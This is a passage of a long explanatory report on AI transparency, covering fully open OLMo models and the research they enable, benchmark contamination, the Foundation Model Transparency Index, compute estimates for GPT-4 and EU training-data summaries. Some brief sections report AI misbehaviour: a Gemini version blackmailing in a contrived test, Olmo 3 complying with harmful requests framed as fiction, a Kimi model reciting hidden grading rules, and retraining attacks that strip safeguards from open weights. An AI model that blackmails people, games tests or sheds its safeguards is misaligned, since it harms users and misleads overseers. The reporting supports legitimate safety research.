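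Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The ministry also promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development, which could go ahead once the company had registered them. If the final rules include these licences, a company could probably keep releasing weights above the thresholds, though the government would know about each release. The details are still uncertain. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

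Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that public consultation on the draft was due to end on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The exemption gives them a reason to publish quickly. A laboratory that publishes a new training method now could still share it with foreign partners later, whereas one that kept it secret might need a licence.

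## OLMo: what researchers can do with a fully disclosed model

Unlike DeepSeek and OpenAI, some developers publish their training data. Since 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has released its OLMo language models along with their training data, training code and intermediate versions. Outside researchers have used this material to trace a model's sentences to its training text, to find which documents gave it an ability, and to check whether its training data contained test questions. Almost all of this work needed the data and would have been impossible with only a description of the architecture and a compute figure.

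### What Ai2 releases

When Ai2 described its first model in *OLMo* (2024), most earlier open releases had consisted only of weights and the code for running them. Ai2 followed it with OLMo 2, with Olmo 3 in November 2025 (the spelling changed), and with Olmo 3.1 a month later. The largest of these models have 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* and a newsletter post by a member of the team, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, anyone can download:

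- The training data. Dolma 3 is a collection of about 9.3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code, mathematics and encyclopaedic text. Ai2 drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from it for the main training run, and publishes separate datasets for the later stages.
- The code for cleaning the data, removing duplicates and test questions, training the model and testing it.
- Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that Ai2 saved at each major stage of training.
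- The logs of the training runs.

Readers can work out the compute themselves. By the rule of 6, one pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the EU's upper threshold.

An open-weight model such as gpt-oss comes with only its final weights, so outsiders can't see when in training it acquired an ability. With intermediate checkpoints and the training data, a researcher can return to a point halfway through training, change what the model trains on next and compare the results.

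Ai2's newest language models, the five Olmicro models released on 30 November 2026, are much smaller, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 checkpoints across the five. The main training run for the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, so many universities could repeat it. A line that Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models predicts the largest one's average test score to within 0.3 points. Outsiders can check this forecast, but not the same kind of forecast that OpenAI made for GPT-4.

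Olmicro's model was Pythia, a set of fully open models that the nonprofit research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Many researchers have used Pythia to study how models memorise text and develop new skills, but it is now dated. Its largest model does about as well as guessing on MMLU, a common multiple-choice exam, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative, is another fully open family, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

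A much larger release appeared in November 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six models, the largest of which has about 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The release includes 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs. The university published the programs that generate the data for the later stages of training.

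### Matching an answer to its training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a program that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds passages in it that also occur, word for word, in the training data. For one OLMo 2 model, the program searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It works as follows:

1. Beforehand, the program sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, rather like the entries in a dictionary.
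2. For each position in the model's answer, it looks up where the rest of the answer would belong in the sorted list. The longest matching passage must be next to that place. Each step of the search halves the part of the list that remains, so half a trillion entries take only about 40 steps.
3. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each matching passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products. These are long or unusual, and the program keeps about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
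4. It shows up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they resemble the question and answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds. In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from AIME, the school mathematics competition. The program found that one step, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared verbatim in data from the later stages of the model's training. Someone who saw only the answer might have assumed that the model had worked out that step itself.

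Liu and colleagues warn that a match in OLMoTrace does not prove that the document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also misses text that differs slightly from the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it did much worse than a competing method on code passages longer than 15 tokens if someone had renamed the variables, because every new name interrupts the match.

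### Finding the data behind a behaviour

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech wanted to know which kinds of document gave Olmo 3 its social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's beliefs, feelings and intentions. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected a model's answer to a given question. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains that Dolma 3's 1.26 billion documents were too many to analyse, so they sampled 5.68 million from across all 576 categories. They added up the influence of each category's documents on four tests, two of reasoning and two of factual knowledge.

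Olmo 3's answers on the social reasoning test depended unusually heavily on stories and on writing in which people talk to each other, including literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads. Its answers on the other three tests depended more on technical and scientific writing. To test whether the link was causal, Matlin and Chakraborty made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from that category. This check matters because influence functions give only estimates, and the sample covered less than half a percent of the documents.

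Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, had traced part of a safety problem in Olmo 3 to individual training examples. In one of the last stages of training, the model learned from pairs of answers, one labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. This made it more capable overall but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when the user presented them as fiction. The examples Goodfire identified were pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire could then alter those pairs and test the effect.

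The same method revealed changes that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, Olmo had become more likely to write stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but a developer could overlook a dangerous one in the same way.

Even a frontier company has found Olmo useful. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team investigated odd behaviours in its own model, Gemini. An early version was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The team swapped parts of the training process between Gemini and Olmo and found that both behaviours came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not.

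### Removing hazardous text before training

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping hazardous material out of a model's training data makes it more resistant to such retraining. They had to train models from scratch, because a finished model has already been trained on whatever was in its data. They trained several on 550 billion tokens, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as one of the Pythia models. One was trained on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

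The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of specialised biological vocabulary. About 92 percent of documents had fewer than two and passed without further checks. A small language model then classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document.

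To measure the effect, the team used biology questions related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Some were too easy to guess, since a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore dropped any that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On a second version of the test, in which the model rated each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

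The team then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing defences, which developers add after the main training. One of those defences, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the team retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

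The filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt, and no combination of defences survived an attack that used both retraining and prompting. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of retraining can probably manage 10,000. They think getting good training material may be harder, since the biology papers and other data they used came from a project that cost over $200,000.

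Several frontier developers had said by then that they filtered their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. OpenAI's statement that it reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss is similarly brief. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters work as well as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had removed. A frontier developer could likewise describe its filter in general terms and report the test results without publishing the hazardous text.

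### How train-test overlap inflates scores

Training data is also necessary for judging test scores. Train-test overlap usually arises like this:

1. Researchers write a test and put the questions and answers online for others to use.
2. A developer's web crawler collects that page, or a copy of it, among billions of others.
3. During training, the model gets better at predicting the text of the page, including the answers.
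4. The developer gives the model the test, and the model recalls some of the answers.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes two other ways that test material can get into training data. Many tests use existing material, such as Wikipedia articles, that the model was probably trained on. A developer may also store the questions that researchers send to its model and train the next one on them.

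Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of unfamiliar questions, but a fifth of the test was in its training data and it gets 95 percent of that part right. Its overall score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 percent. A researcher who can't see the training data might think it better than a rival that scored 65 percent with no overlap, whereas one who can see it can score the two parts separately and find the 60 percent. The separate scores could still mislead, because the leaked questions may also have been easier.

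GPT-4 provided an early example. OpenAI reported strong results on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and said they were free of contamination. But soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, a post on Twitter showed that it had solved all ten pre-2021 problems it was given and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but a difference this large is hard to explain unless GPT-4 had seen the older problems or the newer ones were much harder.

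In 2024, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 30 developers, looking at the latest main model for which each had published test scores. Only nine gave enough information for readers to judge how much the training and test data overlapped. Four of these, including Ai2 and EleutherAI, had published their training data, and the other five, including OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, had published their own analysis of the overlap. The remaining 21 included Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, though DeepSeek later described its filter for R1. Zhang and colleagues counted GPT-4 among the nine despite the Codeforces result, because they checked whether a developer had published an analysis, not whether it was right.

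Researchers can look for overlap without access to the training data. They can give a model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest, or check whether it assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in other orders. Zhang and colleagues consider these methods quite limited, partly because a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has memorised. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that the truthful entry for a closed model's contamination is often "unknown".

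Open weights help to some extent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open-weight base models from Chinese companies on 20 sets of questions. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and the official answer. They recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

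| Base model | Leaked questions in HumanEval, a programming test | Average score on all tests | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted score penalises a model for leaked questions it might have solved anyway, but the method also misses anything the model memorised and did not write out. The method cannot show whether Baidu included the tests deliberately or by accident. With the training data, researchers could search for the questions and see where they came from.

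They found signs of the same problem in later training. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents. On nine of them, it stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden marking scheme. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one.

With a fully open model, researchers can rule out direct overlap between test questions and training data. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OLMo 2 for a detailed case study because the researchers could confirm that none of its training data contained their test stories, which tested whether a model understands that a person can believe something false. The checkpoints also showed that OLMo 2 did no better than chance on these questions until it had read about an eighth of its data. But *Benchmark Contamination* points out that even a question absent from the training data may follow such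 a familiar pattern that the model can answer it without the reasoning it is meant to test.

### Repeating and comparing experiments

A company that offers a model only as a service can change or withdraw it at any time. If a later experiment gives a different result, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the original study was wrong or the model has changed. If the company has withdrawn the model, they can't repeat the experiment at all. Researchers who download the weights avoid these problems. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how developers adapt models after the main training, lists a code for each open model that identifies the exact version used. The list includes several of the OLMo models at every stage of training, so others can repeat each step. This requires the developer to publish the weights but not the data.

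Closed models also make comparisons hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a better score comes from size, design, data or compute. *K2-Horizon* separates some of these causes by comparing an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model with a mixture of experts trained on the same data. The mixture of experts matched the ordinary model or came within a few points of it on every test, with a seventh of the active parameters. Because the data was the same, any gap in scores fairly directly reflects the difference in design.

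### How far the results apply to frontier models

Fully open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and usually smaller. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 96.1 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, slightly more than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Olmo 3 scored 58.1 percent and Qwen 3 scored 67.3, although Ai2 notes that Olmo 3 had trained on about a sixth as many tokens. The models in *K2-Horizon* have narrowed the gap with closed models. On one test of using software tools, the largest beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and came close to another version. It was still well behind in expert-level science, and OpenAI had by then released GPT-6 Astra.

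Results from small models may therefore not hold for large ones. A model much bigger than those in *Deep Ignorance* might infer some of the missing biology from the rest of its training data. Methods probably transfer better than particular findings. A company could apply Goodfire's technique to its own preference data, whatever that data contains. The Google DeepMind study also shows that Olmo can help explain the behaviour of a frontier model.

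Even Olmo's data is not completely transparent, because closed models wrote part of it. argmin's *Open and Shut*, a blog post from July 2026, notes that Ai2 generated some mathematical text with Qwen and used reasoning examples from GPT-4. Anyone can read these texts, but nobody outside Alibaba and OpenAI knows what those models were trained on. This matters more because, as Engels and Nanda found, a teacher model can pass on behaviours that filtering does not remove.

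As with GPT-4, few groups could afford to retrain a frontier model from its recipe. Ai2 used up to 1,024 H100 chips for Olmo 3's main training run. To produce Olmo 3.1's reasoning model, it ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which alone would cost about $226,000 at the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. But most of the studies above did not involve training a large model from scratch. Matlin and Chakraborty analysed a sample of documents, and checking for overlap mainly requires a search.

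### The risks of publishing the data

Publishing training data creates problems that publishing an architecture or a compute figure does not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted, personal or toxic text in the data easier to find. Once others have copied a dataset, its publisher can't reliably remove a person's details from every copy. Ai2 does not collect text from websites that explicitly forbid it, and it places no licence restrictions on its datasets. But other people wrote most of the text, and some of them may object. Companies that have used more doubtful sources have a stronger legal reason to keep their data private, but the people whose work or personal details they used also have a stronger reason to see it.

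Frontier developers could provide some of the scientific benefits without releasing the data. OLMoTrace works for any model if the operator of the service has the training text, so OpenAI could offer a similar search to approved researchers. A competitor with access might learn something about the sources by sending many queries, but OpenAI could limit the number and length of queries. Publishing how much each test overlaps with the training data, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, would reveal even less about the data mix.

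## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and outside estimates of compute

Few companies disclose nearly as much about their models as Ai2 does. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023, scores AI companies on how much they make public. In the latest edition, OpenAI scored 35 out of 100. It earned no points for disclosing its compute, its model's architecture, or the size and make-up of its training data. Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute anyway, as they did for GPT-4 with the help of leaked figures. But they learned much less about GPT-4's data, and the compute used for newer models is harder to estimate.

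### How the index works

The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern how the company made the model, 30 concern the model itself, its tests and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company deals with problems. Each yes earns one point. Wan and colleagues list all the indicators, including these:

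- *Public datasets:* the company names the five largest public datasets, by volume, that it used to build the model.
- *Compute usage for final training run:* the company gives the amount of compute.
- *Basic model properties:* the company gives the types of input and output, the model's size, its components and its architecture. A company that leaves out the size gets no point, even if it gives the rest.

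Some companies rent their chips and don't know how much energy a training run used. They can still earn the index's point for energy use if they disclose that they don't know and name the supplier that has the figure.

In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. Since 2024 it has asked companies to write their own reports, which can include previously unpublished facts. For the 2025 edition it contacted 23 companies, and seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, sent reports. The team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and used an AI agent to look for documents it had missed. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined to take part and received no scores.

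Two members of the team scored each answer independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could challenge them or supply more information. This raised scores by almost 10 points on average, and by 19 points for AI21 Labs.

### The results

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score any company has received. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give outside parties such as auditors access to it. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14.

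Six companies have appeared in every edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Among these six, OpenAI ranked second in 2023, behind Meta. By 2025, OpenAI was fifth and Meta last, while AI21 Labs had risen from fifth to first.

Thirty of the 100 indicators are especially relevant to architecture, data and compute. They cover how a company acquired its data, the data's properties, the compute, and basic information about the model. Converting the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for these topics into points gives a rather different ranking:

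| Company | Total score (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
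| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The team scored OpenAI on its reasoning model o3 and gave it one of these 30 points. OpenAI did much better on safety, earning 60 percent of the points for disclosing risks, 80 percent for the safeguards in the model and 100 percent for the safeguards it offers to customers. Its system cards follow the same pattern.

### The reasons companies gave

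Many companies explained their refusals in their reports or in response to their scores. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, which did not mention safety. It said that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

Google's reasons varied more from one fact to another. It withheld details of its training data partly because attackers might use them to "poison" the data by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. It withheld its costs as confidential business information. For compute, Google argued that the number of operations could reveal trade secrets if combined with the parameter count, a description of the architecture and a summary of the data. It added that "bad actors" could use the same information to reverse-engineer its approach and perhaps find security weaknesses.

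Google is right that these figures reveal more together than separately. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP of compute on a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. If the model was an ordinary transformer trained on one pass through the corpus, the rule of 6 implies that it had about 83 billion parameters. But this is an argument for withholding only one of the three figures. It is also hard to see how an attacker could exploit any of them.

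Wan and colleagues think the wide range of scores shows that secrecy is largely a choice, because some companies disclose everything while others in the same industry disclose nothing. IBM and Writer even publish their costs. IBM says its model cost about $10 million in total, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final training run. However, the model has only 8 billion parameters and was never near the frontier, so IBM had fewer secrets to lose. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what went into a model before they build products on it. Its score therefore shows that full disclosure is possible, but not that it would do OpenAI or Google as little harm.

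### Have companies really become more secretive?

The average score fell from 58 to 41 partly because the team scored different companies in the two years. Five companies from 2024 dropped out, and the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49. Seven of them scored lower, while IBM and Writer improved a great deal.

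The indicators also became harder to meet. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team adapted the rest from older ones. Under the old rules, for example, a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Changes like this could explain some of the remaining six-point fall.

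The clearest evidence of greater secrecy comes from companies that answered a question one year and refused to the next. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024. In 2025 it withheld all three, referring readers to its suppliers' environmental programmes, and stopped giving the size of its training data. It was still much more open overall than in 2023, and its total score was the third highest.

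OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, but disclosed that training took 7.38 million H100 chip-hours. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression because Meta had previously given the number of chips. But chip-hours are more useful for estimating compute than a number of chips without a running time. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, training used about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

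### Problems with the score

A company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Some of the second group may be more secretive, since they scored 3.5 points against 4.6 on six indicators that depend on something anyone can find, such as downloadable weights. But that gap is much smaller than the one in the total scores, so effort probably explains a good deal of the difference. It can't explain OpenAI's low score, because OpenAI wrote its own report and still scored 11 points less than Anthropic, which did not write one.

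All indicators count equally, so publishing the terms of use earns as many points as publishing the training compute. A company could withhold everything about its data, compute, training method and architecture and still score more than 60. DeepSeek's total is lower than OpenAI's, even though DeepSeek earned 10 of the 30 points in the table above and OpenAI earned one. DeepSeek scored lower overall because it disclosed nothing about how people use its model, how it monitors misuse or what safeguards it offers to customers. Those omissions are serious for a regulator but matter less to a scientist who wants to know how DeepSeek made R1.

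Meta and Alibaba also release weights and scored low, since releasing weights earns only one point directly.

A yes-or-no question also gives the same score whether readers can calculate an undisclosed figure or only guess it. Only IBM and Writer got the point for the compute of the final training run. DeepSeek did not, although it had published the number of active parameters and training tokens for R1's base model, from which anyone can calculate the compute.

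Despite these faults, the results for individual topics are informative. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, and none adequately disclosed train-test overlap. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice document some of this information for regulators, but the index counts only public information.

The team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December. Stanford HAI's similarly named *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a separate publication that covers AI as a whole. It reports that companies made over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, and that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers including OpenAI no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift, the report found that 80 of 95 notable models were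 released without their training code. The AI Index also states that transparency declined in 2025, but this seems to be the Foundation Model Transparency Index's result rather than separate evidence.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a database of more than 3,700 models and estimates the training compute of many whose developers withheld it. Its *Estimation* explains the methods. If a developer has published the design and the amount of data, Epoch AI counts the operations, usually with the rule of 6. Otherwise it estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation (the share of peak speed reached).

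Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI assumes that in large training runs they usually reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed. For example, OpenAI reported that training an image model from 2020 took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at 30 percent of that speed the training run used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

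If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores. For each test, staff fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then read off how much compute would produce the score of the model in question. They take the median of these estimates across all the tests. When they tried the method on models whose compute they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

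### Estimating GPT-4

The figures for GPT-4 come from a leak. Four months after GPT-4's release, Patel and Wong (2023) published a detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for subscribers of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. Someone soon posted the details on Twitter. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a copy of those details, reports that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation, which was low partly because failures kept forcing restarts from earlier checkpoints.

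An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With the middle of each range, the sum is:

25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The low and high ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the total at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times GPT-3's compute and twice the EU's threshold.

The leaked design allows a second calculation. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters and trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Each token passed through two of 16 experts, and each expert had about 111 billion parameters. By the rule of 6, the experts alone would account for:

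6 × (2 × 111 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The parts of the model that every token uses would add somewhat more, so the two results agree well. This shows only that the leaked figures are consistent with one another, since they all come from the same source. An earlier rumour described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which gives nearly the same total size. If each token had used two of those larger experts, though, the compute would have been about twice as high.

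OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, which it thinks could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. If the leaked chip count and training time are right, the error must be much smaller. Even at full speed for 100 days, the chips could have performed only 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Utilisation could have been lower than reported. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a figure of only 21 percent for its main training run on A100s, but at that rate GPT-4's total would still have been 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about whether the leak was accurate.

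Other researchers now rely on these numbers. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to put GPT-4's training at 57 million A100-hours, and calculates the environmental damage from that figure. Developers rarely publish such details. In the paper's data, training time was available for 22 percent of the models and the number of chips for 19 percent.

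### Newer models

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of them, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight others, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no number and inferred from their quality and their developers' resources that they were over the threshold. It could not confidently place another 22 models on either side.

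Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their test scores. These models do extra computation when they answer, which raises their scores, so a high score does not show how much compute went into training.

Its figures for GPT-4.5, a conventional model from early 2025, also differ widely. The list of 33 models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona. At 30 percent utilisation, that would be between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the low end is well above the figure in the list.

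Satellite images show how many chips a company could be using, but not what it is using them for. This was less of a problem with GPT-4, because training it reportedly took up a whole cluster for three months. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site near Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size every month. The owner could use the site to train one enormous model, run hundreds of experiments or serve customers.

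The final training run also accounts for only part of the compute a company uses to develop a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop once experiments are included.

In 2026 it is easier to estimate a company's total computing than the compute behind one model. Most compute studies in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from September to November cover chip sales, capacity and spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At $2 an hour, that would pay for about 5 billion hours on H100s, enough for about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 30 percent utilisation, or roughly 250 times GPT-4's estimated compute. But much of the money presumably went on running Claude for customers, so the figure is of little use for estimating the compute behind any single model.

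Outsiders can say little about GPT-6 Astra either, because OpenAI has not published the model's size. Given OpenAI's resources, Astra very likely passed the EU's compute threshold, and it could have exceeded it by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### What withholding compute and data achieves

Withholding GPT-4's training compute gained OpenAI a few months at most. Rivals could probably estimate the figure even sooner, since they buy the same chips, hire one another's staff and know what utilisation to expect. Scientists and governments had to wait for a leak and still can't be sure of the figure. Outsiders know less about the newest models, but the best informed among them are again the competitors that secrecy is meant to keep uninformed. A rounded total would tell these competitors little they could not work out themselves, provided the developer withheld the parameter count.

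Outsiders can also infer part of a model's architecture. Patel and Wong argued that a trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would be too slow to serve customers at reading speed, even on eight of the newest chips. GPT-4 was fast enough and fairly cheap, so it had to be using only some of its parameters for each token. They thought OpenAI kept the design secret because others could copy it, not because it endangered humanity. If so, secrecy had some commercial value, at least until the leak.

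Outsiders can try to measure the buildings, electricity and money that a training run uses, but these would look much the same whether the training text came from licensed newspapers or pirated books. Even the GPT-4 leak, which gave the number of layers, named only Common Crawl and RefinedWeb, two collections of web pages, as data sources. The Decoder describes the other suggested sources, including Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and a large collection of textbooks, as speculation.

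Secrecy about data is therefore much more effective than secrecy about compute, and it harms authors and scientists more than it harms rivals. A carefully chosen mix of data has commercial value, so this doesn't prove that companies withhold their sources to avoid lawsuits. But Wan and colleagues note that copyright cases give companies a reason to say less about their data, and that reason would remain even if rivals could learn nothing from the disclosure.

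## The EU's required summaries of training content

Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market have had to publish a summary of its training data, which outsiders can rarely work out. The leading developers had published none by March 2026. OpenAI issued one for GPT-5.5 in late July, four days before the European Commission gained the power to fine companies. OpenAI named one public dataset in the summary and none of the websites it had crawled. Researchers in Dublin have given most of the large companies' summaries mediocre grades for transparency and often lower grades for usefulness.

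### What the law requires

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, every provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the material on which it trained its model. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that open the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while taking account of the need to protect trade secrets.

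Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, and developers of open models must publish one too. The Commission hopes the summaries will also help people whose personal data went into a model, companies that build products on it, and researchers. Developers could use them to find out whether someone has distilled their models.

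The duty takes effect in stages:

- 2 August 2025: providers of new models must publish a summary by the time they put the model on the EU market.
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can enforce the duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
- 2 August 2027: providers must have published summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. They may leave gaps if the information is no longer available or would take a disproportionate effort to recover, but they must explain why.

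None of the fields concerns a model's architecture or training compute, which providers document confidentially for regulators.

### What the form asks for

The form has three parts. The first covers the identity of the provider and the model, and the types and amounts of data. The second covers the sources, with separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The third covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal material.

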